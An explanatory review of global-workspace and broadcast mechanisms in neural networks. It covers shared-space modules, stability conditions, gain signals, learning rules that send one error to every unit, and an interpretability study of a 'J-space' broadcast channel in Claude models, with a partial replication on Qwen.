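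They therefore combined four training objectives. Matched pairs trained the system to translate each item into its partner and to give both similar vectors in the shared space. Unmatched data trained it on full cycles and on "demi-cycles", in which an item goes into the shared space and straight back to its own format. The image and text modules stayed frozen, so only the encoders and decoders learned.

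The main experiment used synthetic images of a single shape, each with a description of the shape's colour, size, position and orientation. When the descriptions were lists of numbers, 5,000 matched pairs plus unmatched data gave translations about as accurate as 30,000 matched pairs alone. Across two synthetic datasets and two kinds of description, adding unmatched data reduced the number of matched pairs needed by a factor of about four to seven.

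However, these savings came from the cycles, not the shared space. Models trained on translation and full cycles also needed fewer matched pairs, even when they weren't trained to align the two formats in the shared space. The shared space mattered for transfer. Devillers and colleagues trained a classifier to pick the odd one out of three images, then tested it on descriptions instead. It performed well only if the underlying model had an aligned shared space.

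The full system also did better on photographs: a simple classifier reading from the shared space put 55.7% of ImageNet photographs into the right one of 1,000 categories, compared with 50.3% when the model had learned only to align images and captions, not to decode anything back into the modules' formats. But the system had just two modules, so nothing had to compete for the workspace, and the researchers ran most of the experiments only once.

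### Addition by repeated steps

A workspace can also let modules work in sequence on the same piece of information. *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace* (Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen, 2025) describes a system with an input module that reads a digit, an adding module that adds 1 to the number in the workspace, and an output module. To add 3 to 2, the system has to load the 2, apply the adding module three times, and output 5. Sums above 9 wrap around, so 8 + 3 gives 1.

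At each step, a small LSTM sets three gates that add up to 1 and determine how much each module contributes to the workspace. With hand-designed modules and a simple code for the digits, the LSTM learned the right order of steps for all 90 problems. With learned modules and images of handwritten digits, accuracy was 90.0%.

The researchers then tested the system on adding numbers they had left out of the training set. It did significantly better than an ordinary LSTM and a transformer in all but one condition. But they used the hand-designed version for this comparison, so the module that adds 1 worked perfectly before training began, while the ordinary networks had to learn addition from examples. The result supports reusing a module that already works, but it doesn't show how much the workspace contributed.

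This system also has a central controller, an LSTM that selects which module runs at each step. The LSTM receives only the number to be added as input, not the contents of the workspace. Having a workspace therefore doesn't guarantee decentralised coordination. In the 2021 design, by contrast, access depends on how well the modules' states match the contents of the slots.

### Stable modules can become unstable together

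A microphone and a loudspeaker both work well separately, but they howl if the microphone picks up the loudspeaker's output. Recurrent modules that feed into each other can fail in the same way. Suppose two modules have states x and y. Each state decays to zero if left alone, but each module also excites the other with strength a:

dx/dt = −x + ay

dy/dt = −y + ax

The sum x + y then changes at the rate (a − 1)(x + y), so any activity dies away if a is 0.5 but grows without limit if a is 2, even though neither module has changed. If x instead excites y while y inhibits x equally strongly, the feedback is negative, and x² + y² shrinks at the same rate however large a is.

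Ennis, Kozachkov and Slotine (2023), in *Contraction Properties of the Global Workspace Primitive*, worked out when a network with a central workspace module is certain to be stable. Their criterion is contraction. A network is contracting if, for the same input, any two starting states converge exponentially, so that the effects of a disturbance fade. Suppose every module is contracting on its own at a rate of at least λ and connects only to the central module. The whole network is then contracting if each connection to or from the centre satisfies

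‖L‖ < λ/(g√(p − 1))

Here ‖L‖ is the most that the connection can amplify a signal, p is the number of modules including the central one, and g is the steepest slope of the function applied to signals between modules.

If λ and g are both 1, the limit is 1 for two modules, as in the example above. It falls to 1/2 for five modules and 1/4 for seventeen, because more signals can add up at the centre. If all seventeen modules were connected to each other, the same worst-case reasoning would give a limit of 1/16, so a workspace permits stronger links. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since negative feedback, for instance, can be much stronger without causing instability.

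The experiments in fact used negative feedback, so they didn't test this new limit. Ennis and colleagues trained networks to classify small images into ten categories after receiving them as long sequences. Each module had 32 units with random internal weights that never changed. Training adjusted only the connections between modules and the input and output layers. These are the results for 24 modules:

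| Connected pairs of modules | Trainable parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each module with a central one | 34,313 | 62.6% |
| Random 5% | 24,074 | 34.2% |
| Random 50% | 142,858 | 68.9% |
| All | 293,386 | 53.6% |

The workspace did well for its size, but connecting a random half of the module pairs gave the best accuracy, using about four times as many parameters as the workspace. The workspace network also needed its negative-feedback constraint to stay stable. Without it, a 16-module network's loss stayed above 10²³ and its accuracy was no better than guessing.

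They also removed modules one at a time after training. In the 24-module workspace network, accuracy stayed above 50% in more than half of these tests, and workspace networks generally withstood the loss of a module better than the other networks did. However, removing the central module ruined performance. A workspace can therefore make the outer modules less dependent on each other, but they all depend on the central module.

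### How large have these systems been?

Most of these networks are tiny by current standards. The image generators with four modules have between 1 and 1.8 million parameters. The agents in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) have a workspace that broadcasts only 16 numbers.

Jahshan, Ben Ishay and Yavits (2026) ran a much larger trial in *MANAR*, with models of up to 150 million parameters. They replaced a transformer's attention with a two-stage process. Each layer retrieves a few dozen vectors from a learned memory and updates them with information from all the tokens. The layer then updates each token using these vectors and the tokens near it. Because the number of vectors is fixed, the computation grows much more slowly with the length of the text. At 4,096 tokens, one layer ran 14.8 times as fast as ordinary attention.

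The average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, also rose from 83.4 to 85.1, and accuracy on ImageNet rose from 81.8% to 83.9%. But a stronger pretrained version of the same ImageNet baseline, which the researchers used in another experiment, scored nearly as high, at 83.4%. With a small memory, the GLUE score was only 83.8, so most of that gain may have come from storing more rather than from broadcasting.

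Researchers can also add this kind of workspace to an existing model. Jahshan and colleagues copied the attention weights of a trained language model into the new layers and trained it for another 5,000 steps. The resulting model scored 83.5 on GLUE, almost the same as the original. But the units that share the workspace are again tokens, which all pass through the same weights, so even this trial didn't test whether a workspace can coordinate specialist modules at scale. Tokens can also get information directly from their neighbours. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) warns that a trained model may bypass its broadcast if information has another route, so it uses four modules with no other link between them.

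Researchers have also begun to apply the idea to large language models. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes a "Global Key-Value Workspace" that another group built into pretrained language models. In *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs* (2026), each module is a complete language-model agent. Many multi-agent systems use a blackboard, a shared memory that each agent must check before acting. The paper proposes replacing the blackboard with a broadcast that reaches all the agents at once, so that each can evaluate the message according to its own specialty. These modules are much larger, but they are separate models that exchange messages, not parts of a single network.

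## Can a global signal coordinate modules without carrying content?

A workspace gives modules specific content, such as a digit to add or the position of a ball. A gain signal can be as simple as one number, the same for every unit, so it cannot pass one module's results to another. It can still change how strongly the modules influence each other, because each unit combines the signal with its own input.

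### One number and two modules

Suppose module A has some evidence that the answer to a question is yes, and module B has slightly weaker evidence that it is no. Their outputs range from −1 (a firm no) to 1 (a firm yes), and each module also receives half of the other's output:

A = tanh[g(0.3 + 0.5B)]

B = tanh[g(−0.2 + 0.5A)]

Here g is the gain, and tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps the outputs between −1 and 1. With a gain of 1, A settles at 0.26 and B at −0.07, so each leans towards its own evidence. If the gain rises to 4, A rises to 0.99 and pulls B up to 0.83. B's output is now yes, against its own evidence, even though the weights and the evidence haven't changed.

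The two modules form a feedback loop, like a microphone and a loudspeaker. At a gain of 1 the feedback dies away, but at a gain of 4 it builds up until the modules' outputs level off. This makes the modules agree, but they can agree on the wrong answer. If both had started at a firm no, they would have settled at −0.63 and −0.97, even though the evidence for yes is stronger.

A global signal can also move thresholds. Suppose two modules run only when their input exceeds a shared threshold, and their inputs are 0.6 and 0.9. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 stops the module with the weaker input, and the sender needs no information about which module that is. But no threshold would stop the module with the stronger input and leave the other running, because a single number can only act on differences that already exist between the modules.

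### Gain in a simulated brain

Shine, Aburn and colleagues (2018), in *The modulation of neural gain facilitates a transition*, found a similar jump in a simulation of 76 brain regions, connected according to data on the macaque brain. All regions had the same gain, which set the steepness of their S-shaped response curves, and the same excitability, which multiplied the input they received from each other. When both were low, the regions had little effect on each other. As the gain rose, the regions' oscillations abruptly synchronised. In simulated brain scans, Q fell and activity became more correlated between modules. This integration was greatest at high gain and intermediate excitability.

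The same gain also affected regions differently. The S-shaped curve is steepest in the middle, so a region responds most strongly when its input is usually near the middle. Close to the boundary, the 22 most interconnected regions had a higher effective gain than the rest.

The simulated brain had no task to perform, so the simulation can't show whether switching between these states is useful. In *Transitions in information processing dynamics at the whole-brain network level* (2019), Li, Han and colleagues note that integrated states are common in complex tasks, such as holding items in working memory. The brain may also have a separate signal for switching in each direction. In *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2020), Coronel, Orio and Cofré cite studies suggesting that noradrenaline promotes integration while acetylcholine, another neuromodulator, promotes segregation.

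### Cultured neurons

Experiments on living neurons are less encouraging for uniform signals. In 2018, Hideaki Yamamoto of Tohoku University and others grew rat neurons on glass in four small modules and varied the connections between them. According to AIMR's *Neuroscience* (2019), a summary from one of the university's research institutes, segregated and integrated activity coexisted only when the modules were almost uncoupled. With stronger coupling, integrated activity dominated. Béna and Goodman's artificial modules likewise specialised only when very few links joined them.

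In *Modular architecture facilitates noise-driven control of synchrony in neuronal networks*, Yamamoto, Spitzner and colleagues (2023) then tested how such cultures respond to outside signals. Without stimulation, the cultures fired in bursts that spread through the whole network. The researchers shone light on a few neurons in two of the four modules, choosing a new random selection every 400 milliseconds. This broke up the bursts, which returned when the light stopped. The median share of neurons taking part in a burst fell by 54% in cultures with one line of connections between neighbouring modules, but by only 21% in those with three lines and 25% in those with no modules.

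Extra potassium was the closest thing to a global gain signal in these experiments. It made neurons throughout the culture more excitable, and the bursts became more frequent but still spread through the network. The cultures were already synchronised without the potassium, although AIMR's press release *Why Are the Brain's Nerve Cells Organized into Modules?* describes it as triggering a synchronised response. The potassium experiment had only four samples, too few for the researchers to run a significance test.

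Light seems to have worked where potassium failed mainly because it affected different neurons at different times, while the potassium affected all of them at once. The light was also local and the potassium global, but this difference seems less important. In supplementary experiments, Yamamoto and colleagues scattered the light over all four modules, and this also broke up the bursts.

The light may have had this effect because extra firing uses up neurotransmitter. In a computer model, the synapses in stimulated modules recovered to only about 50% of their full reserves between bursts, compared with 80% before stimulation. A burst could still spread within a module, where connections are dense, but it often failed to cross the few connections to the next one. In a version with three axons running to each neighbouring module, the median share of neurons taking part in a burst fell from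 81% to 27%.

In these cultures, a uniform signal changed how often the modules fired but didn't separate them. This is only weak evidence against gain signals in general, because potassium is a crude substitute for a neuromodulator and the modules had no tasks to coordinate.

### Gain in artificial networks

Artificial networks can use a global signal to reduce interference between tasks. In context-dependent gating, which Masse and colleagues described in 2018, a signal identifying the current task switches off a different random subset of units for each task, so learning a new task disturbs fewer of the weights that earlier tasks need. The signal reaches all the gated units, and each has its own fixed response to it, but someone has to supply the task's identity. Miconi and colleagues instead trained networks to produce their own modulatory signal, which controls how much the connections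 change while the network is running.

More recent systems inspired by neuromodulation often send every unit a different number. Razavi Rohani, Khajavi and colleagues (2026), in *NeuMoSync*, added a controller that receives the current input and a summary of every neuron's state and history. It sends each neuron four coefficients. Two set how much the neuron relies on its current weights and on a slow-moving average of its past weights:

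w_i = α_i θ_i + β_i φ_i

where θ_i are the current weights and φ_i the averaged ones. The other two coefficients change the neuron's response to negative inputs and add an offset to its output. A network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons therefore receives about 800 separate settings for each input.

This helped networks keep learning through long series of tasks, especially when they had to memorise new random labels each time. But the controller adjusts every neuron individually, so it is much more like a central controller than a shared gain signal. The objection applies less strongly to *GAIN* (2026), which adapts a transformer to a new subject area by scaling the output of its attention layers. It has no such controller, but still uses a separate multiplier for each dimension.

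Language models have one single-number gain, the sampling temperature T. The probability of choosing token i is proportional to e^(z_i/T), where z_i is the model's score for that token, so a low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores. But the temperature acts only on the final scores, after the last layer, so it can't coordinate anything inside the model.

Gain can also affect learning. In a simple model with input x, weight w, gain g and output y = gwx, an ordinary gradient step changes w in proportion to (t − y)gx, where t is the target. Doubling the gain doubles the change for the same error. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) uses this effect to imitate bursts of noradrenaline. A surprising error raises the gain, so the network adapts quickly, and the gain then decays to its usual level.

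### Sending one error to every unit

A learning signal has a harder job, because different weights need to change in different directions. Backpropagation, the standard training method, solves this by calculating a separate error signal for every unit. It changes the weight from unit j to unit i by

Δw_ij = −η δ_i φ′(h_i) a_j

Here a_j is the activity of the sending unit, φ′(h_i) is the slope of the receiving unit's response, and η is the learning rate. The error signal δ_i is the rate at which the network's loss would change if unit i became more active. Backpropagation works it out from the next layer's error signals:

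δ_i = Σ_k w_ki φ′(h_k) δ_k

Backpropagation sends errors backwards through the same weights that carried activity forwards. There is no good evidence that brains can do this, so neuroscientists have looked for learning rules that need less specific feedback. A three-factor rule changes each connection according to the product of the sending unit's activity, some function of the receiving unit's activity, and a global signal such as dopamine. Every connection receives the same signal, but each changes by a different amount because its local activity differs.

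Some units push an output up and others push it down. When the output is too high, the first group should become less active and the second more active, but a shared signal doesn't indicate which group a unit belongs to. *Credit Assignment Through Broadcasting a Global Error Vector* (Clark, Abbott and Chung, 2021) avoids this problem by allowing no negative weights after the first layer. In a network with one output, more activity in any hidden unit can then only raise the output, so a single error is enough to determine which way each weight should change.

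To handle K outputs, they made each unit a list of K numbers, one for each output, and sent the same K errors to all of them:

Δw_ij ∝ −G_i Σ_μ a_jμ e_μ

where e_μ is the error on output μ, a_jμ is the matching number in the sending unit, and G_i is 1 if the receiving unit is active and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the score for "cat" is 0.6 too high and the score for "dog" is 0.6 too low, so the errors are 0.6 and −0.6. A sending unit with the values 2 and 1 gets a sum of 0.6, and its weights to active units decrease. A unit with the values 1 and 3 gets −1.2, and its weights increase.

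Clark and colleagues proved that, for each training example, these changes have the same sign as those backpropagation would make. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, their rule had an error rate of 47.6% in fully connected networks, compared with 47.0% for backpropagation. In convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image, the error rates were 33.7% and 30.9%.

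But the restrictions make the network itself worse. In locally connected networks, whose units each see a small patch of the image, the error rate with the restrictions was 41.1% for the broadcast rule and 41.0% for backpropagation. Backpropagation in the same type of network without the restrictions had an error rate of 32.3%. The computation also grows with the number of outputs. A language model choosing among 100,000 tokens would need 100,000 numbers in every unit, although Clark and colleagues suggest giving each category a binary code, which would reduce this to 17.

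### Learning how to read the error

*Error Broadcast and Decorrelation as a Potential Artificial and Natural Learning Mechanism* (Erdogan, Pehlevan and Erdogan, 2025) removed the restriction on weights. It started from the fact that if a predictor has the smallest possible average squared error, its errors are uncorrelated with anything calculated from the input. A hidden unit's activity is calculated from the input, so if it correlates with the output error, the network is failing to use some of the information it has.

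Each layer keeps a running estimate R of the correlations between its units' activity and the output errors. When a new set of errors e arrives, the layer calculates q = Re. In the basic version, the weights then change by

Δw_ij ∝ −q_i φ′(h_i) a_j

This is the backpropagation rule with q_i in place of δ_i. All layers receive the same errors, but each unit weights them according to its own record of past correlations. An older method, direct feedback alignment, weights them with fixed random numbers. It can work because the forward weights gradually adapt to the random feedback.

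Erdogan and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10, using Clark and colleagues' results for the global error vector. The figures are percentages of photographs classified correctly.

| Network | Direct feedback alignment | Global error vector | Error decorrelation | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 52.1 | 52.4 | 55.5 | 56.4 |
| Convolutional | 58.4 | 66.3 | 66.4 | 75.2 |
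| Locally connected | 62.2 | 58.9 | 64.3 | 67.8 |

Error decorrelation came within a point of backpropagation in the fully connected network but fell almost nine points short in the convolutional one. A layer could remove every correlation by becoming inactive, so the researchers added penalties that keep its activity strong and varied. They haven't tested the method on much larger datasets. Neither they nor Clark and colleagues divided their networks into specialist modules, so these results are evidence about how individual units can learn from a shared error.

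### One reward for a billion weights

A list of errors at least indicates which outputs were wrong. A single reward doesn't, so the weights have to discover their own contributions by trial and error. Suppose a trial nudges each of N weights up or down at random by the same small amount. Let b_i be the effect of weight i on the reward. If each weight knows only its own nudge and the total change in reward, its estimate of its own effect is

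estimate_i = b_i + Σ_(j≠i) ±b_j

The sum is noise from all the other weights. If the effects are equally large, the noise is typically √(N − 1) times the size of the signal, which is 10 times for 101 weights and about 1,000 times for a million. Averaging over n trials reduces the noise only by a factor of √n, so the number of trials needed grows in proportion to N. Clark and colleagues call the variance of such methods "prohibitively large". Nudging units instead of weights helps because a network has far fewer units than weights, but the noise still grows with the size of the network.

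Reinforcement learning for language models also starts from a reward for each answer, but it normally uses backpropagation to turn that reward into a separate signal for every weight. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, did without backpropagation and still fine-tuned all the weights of models with billions of parameters. As *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) explains, an evolution strategy adds random changes ε_k to the weights θ, scores each altered model, and combines the changes in proportion to their normalised scores z_k:

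θ ← θ + (α/n) Σ_k z_k ε_k

where n is the number of altered models and α sets the size of the step. Each trial therefore provides one number for all the weights. Qiu and colleagues report that their method outperformed established reinforcement learning methods in several respects, including training stability and tolerance of delayed rewards.

This is surprising, because the calculation above suggests that a billion weights would need about a billion trials. A possible explanation is that only a few combinations of weights in an already trained model affect the reward much, so most of the noise terms would be close to zero.

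Training from scratch probably offers less of this advantage. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) trained a small model to predict text one character at a time, using a kind of random change that takes less computation. Large populations were critical, and a population of two did much worse on the same data. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, refined this method and tested it on already trained models with up to 14 billion parameters. Their version did better than the original in 11 of 14 settings and significantly worse in none, but this comparison did not include backpropagation.

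Rules that send back more detailed errors have had trouble scaling too. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), which compares alternatives to backpropagation, finds that the largest successes still come mostly from methods that pass errors back through the network or follow the gradient closely. Strictly local rules scale much less well. One alternative, product feedback alignment, reached 69.3% on ImageNet with a medium-sized image classifier, compared with 69.7% for backpropagation, but no results were reported for GPT-scale models.

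*Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures* (2024) used direct feedback alignment, with optical hardware, to train a language transformer with a billion parameters. The researchers trained the final layer differently, and the model could use only the previous 24 tokens, or about a sentence, as context. The result shows that broadcast errors can train a network of that size, but the short context makes it a poor test of whether they could replace backpropagation in a modern language model.

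## Do large language models have an internal broadcast channel?

Every layer of a transformer can read the residual stream, but one layer can also write information there that only one other layer uses, so not everything in the stream is a broadcast. A broadcast channel would be a part of the stream's content that many components read and use in different ways. Nobody designs such a channel into an ordinary language model, so if one exists, it must have formed during training.

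In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for a broadcast channel in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. The usual sign that something has reached a person's global workspace is that the person can describe it. The researchers therefore searched for internal representations that a model is disposed to put into words, and tested whether the model also uses them for other purposes.

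### The Jacobian lens

The search starts by measuring how a small change to the residual stream at one layer affects the last layer. Let h_ℓ,t be the stream at layer ℓ and token position t. The Jacobian ∂h_final,t′/∂h_ℓ,t is a table of the rates at which each number in the final stream at position t′ changes with each number in h_ℓ,t. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this table over 1,000 prompts, over all positions t, and over all positions t′ from t onward:

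J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′/∂h_ℓ,t

Averaging matters because the same change can have different effects in different contexts. Suppose moving the stream in one direction raises the score for "spider" by 1 in every context, while moving it in another raises the score by 2 in half the contexts and lowers it by 2 in the rest. The average effects are 1 and 0, so only the first direction counts as a disposition to say "spider".

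A model normally multiplies its final vector by a matrix, W_U, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, applies the same matrix to an earlier layer:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling of the vector. The result is a ranked list of tokens that the activation tends to make the model say, immediately or later. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

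An older method, the logit lens, applies W_U directly, as if every layer used the same code as the final layer. The two methods agree closely in the last several layers, but the J-lens also produces interpretable words in earlier layers. Anthropic published several invited replies to the paper as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In one, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind points out that most of the J-lens's measured advantage comes from counting effects on later tokens as well as the next one.

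Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction in the stream linked to one token. The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so combinations of these directions may be able to produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that are weighted sums of only a few of these directions, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. They can then split any activation into the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder. The same stream carries both parts, so the J-space has no units of its own.

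### Swapping a spider for an ant

Finding "spider" in a readout doesn't show that the model uses it. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the amounts of two lens directions in the stream:

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c), where c = V⁺h

The columns of V are the directions for "spider" and "ant", and its pseudoinverse, V⁺, gives the amount of each in the stream. The vector c holds these two amounts, and σ swaps them. If the stream contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", it contains 0.5 units of "spider" and 3 of "ant" after the swap, and everything outside these two directions stays the same. Making this swap at every token position changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

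They repeated the test on 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step, each time swapping in another concept from the same category. The answer that fitted the new concept became the model's most likely output in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether these swaps worked only because the direction for "ant" includes some of the direction for "6". They swapped either the intermediate concept or the answer itself at different depths, and compared the effects. If the overlap were the only reason, both swaps should take effect at the same depth, but the intermediate swap typically took effect about 17% earlier.

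Other examples suggest that the model computes intermediate results and uses them. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readout at successively later layers. In a rhyming couplet, Sonnet 4.5 had "fight" in its J-space before it began the second line, which ended with "the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "the morning light", so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it.

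To test whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the stream, Gurnee and colleagues built representations of concepts from average activations, without using the lens. They split each representation into a J-space component and a remainder, and swapped these separately in two tasks. In one, the model had to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. The other was two-step reasoning, this time with 90 prompts.

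| What they swapped | New item in the top five when naming | New answer ranked first in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant J-space content held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component made up only 6–7% of the variance of a representation in the naming task and typically 10–15% in the reasoning task. The naming result follows partly from the method, since the lens identifies directions that lead to words. The reasoning result is more informative, because the model never has to output the intermediate concept. The rest of the representation also had some effect in the reasoning task, but apparently mostly by changing the J-space content in later layers.

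### Does one edit reach several functions?

A signal sent from one circuit to just one other could also pass the spider test. Evidence for a broadcast requires showing that changing one representation affects several different functions. Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes replacing a model's representation of "France" with "China" in questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. The same edit changed the answers to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan.

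The full test used four kinds of item: countries, months, animals and number words. Each kind had four items, which allowed 12 swaps from one item to another. Each swap was tried on that kind's four functions, for a total of 192 trials. The right new answer came first in 76 trials, or 40%. Doubling the size of the change raised this to 101, or 53%.

These totals don't show how often the same swap worked for all four functions. If each trial had an independent 40% chance of success, all four would succeed only about 2.5% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, since successes were concentrated among countries and failures among number words. Swaps mostly failed when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens direction. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space or represent them in directions that don't match single words.

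Anthropic argues that a single edit could not have changed all the answers if each type of question used its own stored representation of the country. That seems too strong, because the lens averages over many contexts. Its direction for "France" could therefore be a mixture of several representations, and an edit along it could change each of them a little. The result still shows that one direction linked to a word can influence several functions, which is most of what a broadcast requires.

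### What gets by without it

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether every process in the model depends on the J-space. If so, the J-space might just be a measure of whatever the model is doing. They used eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text.

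"Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all the tasks, so its presence doesn't show that a task depends on it. However, the researchers made the swap only at the question's tokens. The model could have continued in Spanish by attending to the passage, where the J-space was unchanged.

A second experiment, with 11 passages broken into lines of similar length, is harder to explain this way, because the swap covered every position. To continue such a passage, a model has to track the number of characters in the line. No numbers appeared in the readout while it did this, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When asked for the length of a line, the model answered 46, and the same swap changed this to 65. When asked for the first letter of the number, it answered F, which the swap changed to S. The model evidently tracked the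 count throughout but represented it in the J-space only when it had to report the count or use it for another task.

The cognitive neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory, describe a further test that they suggested. The model read a passage that implied France without naming it, then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction from the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it wrongly name France about five times as often when it had to name a different country.

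Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, across a band of layers. They spared the words the model was most likely to output next, to avoid simply blocking its answer. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step reasoning fell almost to zero. Sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage were almost unaffected, but performance on summarising, translating and writing sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems fell less when the model could write out its working, perhaps because the text then stored the intermediate results.

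The J-space therefore seems to serve tasks that apply information flexibly, while routine tasks can bypass it. But Gurnee and colleagues can't yet predict which tasks will need it. They suggest that one could define automatic processing as whatever doesn't depend on the J-space, but then automatic tasks would bypass it by definition.

### Where the channel operates and how much it holds

If layers are numbered from 0 to 100 by depth, the J-space carries meaningful content from about layer 38 to layer 92. Readouts from earlier layers are mostly noise, while those from later layers show the token the model is about to produce. Within the 38–92 range, the same concepts tend to stay at the top of the readout across neighbouring tokens. The early layers might also have shared content that the lens can't read, since a single average matrix may be a poor approximation of all the computation between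 them and the output.

At a typical position in this band, about 25 lens directions are more active than chance would predict. Together they explain less than 10% of the variance in the stream beyond what random directions would, so most of what the model represents is outside the J-space.

Twenty-five directions may represent far fewer than 25 ideas. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words and checked which ones appeared in the readout at each comma. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far appeared anywhere in the band, and only one or two at any single layer. When all the words came from one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few words, including words the model hadn't read yet. The model was probably representing the category through many of its members. When the category changed, the old words disappeared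 within a few tokens.

Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the J-space's content at one moment may be closer to a single "state of mind" than to dozens of separate items. Patrick Butlin, of the nonprofit Eleos AI Research, and three co-authors point out that the true capacity could instead be larger than measured, because the lens only has directions for single tokens and can miss concepts that take several tokens to name. Both points make it hard to compare the J-space with the one to four items that Baars and colleagues attribute to the human workspace.

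The limit also applies separately at each token position. A model reading a thousand tokens has a thousand J-spaces, and attention can retrieve content from the earlier ones. The limit is therefore a much weaker bottleneck than a single workspace for the whole text would be.

### How does content get in?

The task influences what enters the J-space. In one experiment, the model read a passage whose next word should be an adjective. When asked to predict the next word, it chose an adjective, but "adjective" did not appear in the readout. When asked what part of speech the next word would be, "adjective" appeared at three positions while the model was still reading the same passage.

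A model can also make a concept appear in the readout when asked. When told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, Sonnet 4.5 copied the sentence correctly with "orange" at the top of the readout. A concept appeared less often when the model was told to ignore it than when told to think about it, but more often than when the concept wasn't mentioned.

These results suggest some kind of selection, but Gurnee and colleagues haven't found the mechanism. Many circuits might each add content to the J-space when their own conditions are met, or a few components might control access for all of them. In the second case, the J-space could have a central controller.

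### Which components amplify and relay it?

If the J-space is a broadcast channel, the model's weights should be unusually responsive to it. Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions into the next layer's MLP and measured the size of the output relative to that for random directions. For lens directions, this gain was about 1 before the workspace band and rose to roughly 10 within it. The directions that individual MLP neurons write to the stream had a gain of about 1 throughout.

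This gain is only a rough measure, because an MLP's response to one direction depends on what else is in the residual stream. A high gain could also come from a few very sensitive neurons rather than a broadcast. A separate analysis of the connections to individual neurons makes this less likely. Anthropic reports that far more components read from and write to J-space patterns than ordinary patterns, about a hundred times as many in some parts of the network.

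An MLP processes each token separately, so attention heads have to carry content between tokens. The researchers scored the heads in the workspace band on how strongly they transmit lens directions and how faithfully they copy them, and called the top 1% "broadcast heads". Heads chosen the same way for other sets of directions scored lower on both measures. One of these sets was the lens directions after a random rotation, which keeps the angles between them but changes where they point.

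Removing the broadcast heads changed the content of the J-space much more than it changed the model's immediate output. In the most affected layers, 67% of the top 25 words in the readout stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% when the researchers removed random heads from the same layers. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

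The effect was larger in an experiment that required moving information from one part of the text to another. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have inserted a thought into its activations, and they added a lens direction to them, such as the one for "lightning", while the model read the message. The model then had to report what it detected. Removing the broadcast heads lowered the rate of correct reports from 0.54 to 0.09, while removing random heads did not lower it. This is good causal evidence that a small set of heads relays J-space content.

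Butlin and colleagues are more cautious about what this implies. The lens selects directions with large effects on the output, so these directions should probably have large effects inside the network too. The broadcast heads' scores are averages, so different heads might relay different fragments of the J-space. In that case, the model would have many representations with similar privileges but no single channel.

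### Another model, and an imperfect lens

Nanda is convinced that models have a working memory for intermediate results, but regards the lens as only an approximation of it. A model that computes (3 + 4) × 2 in one pass has to store the 7 somewhere, and every later layer gets its information from the residual stream. Writing a result in a consistent direction is also efficient if many circuits may need it, because they can all read it there. A result that only one circuit uses does not have to be written in such a direction.

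This argument doesn't require the directions to match words. Nanda expects a model to have a direction for twenty-two even if its vocabulary contains only single digits. The J-lens can't directly label such a concept or show how concepts are combined. For example, a readout containing "dog", "man" and "bite" wouldn't show who bit whom.

Nanda tested the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. The results were mixed:

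| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item the model is about to name | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Multilingual tasks and misspelled words | Replicated |
| Two-step factual recall | Swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step |
| Division into bands of layers | Similar, but less clear |
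| Rhyme planning and arithmetic | Did not replicate |

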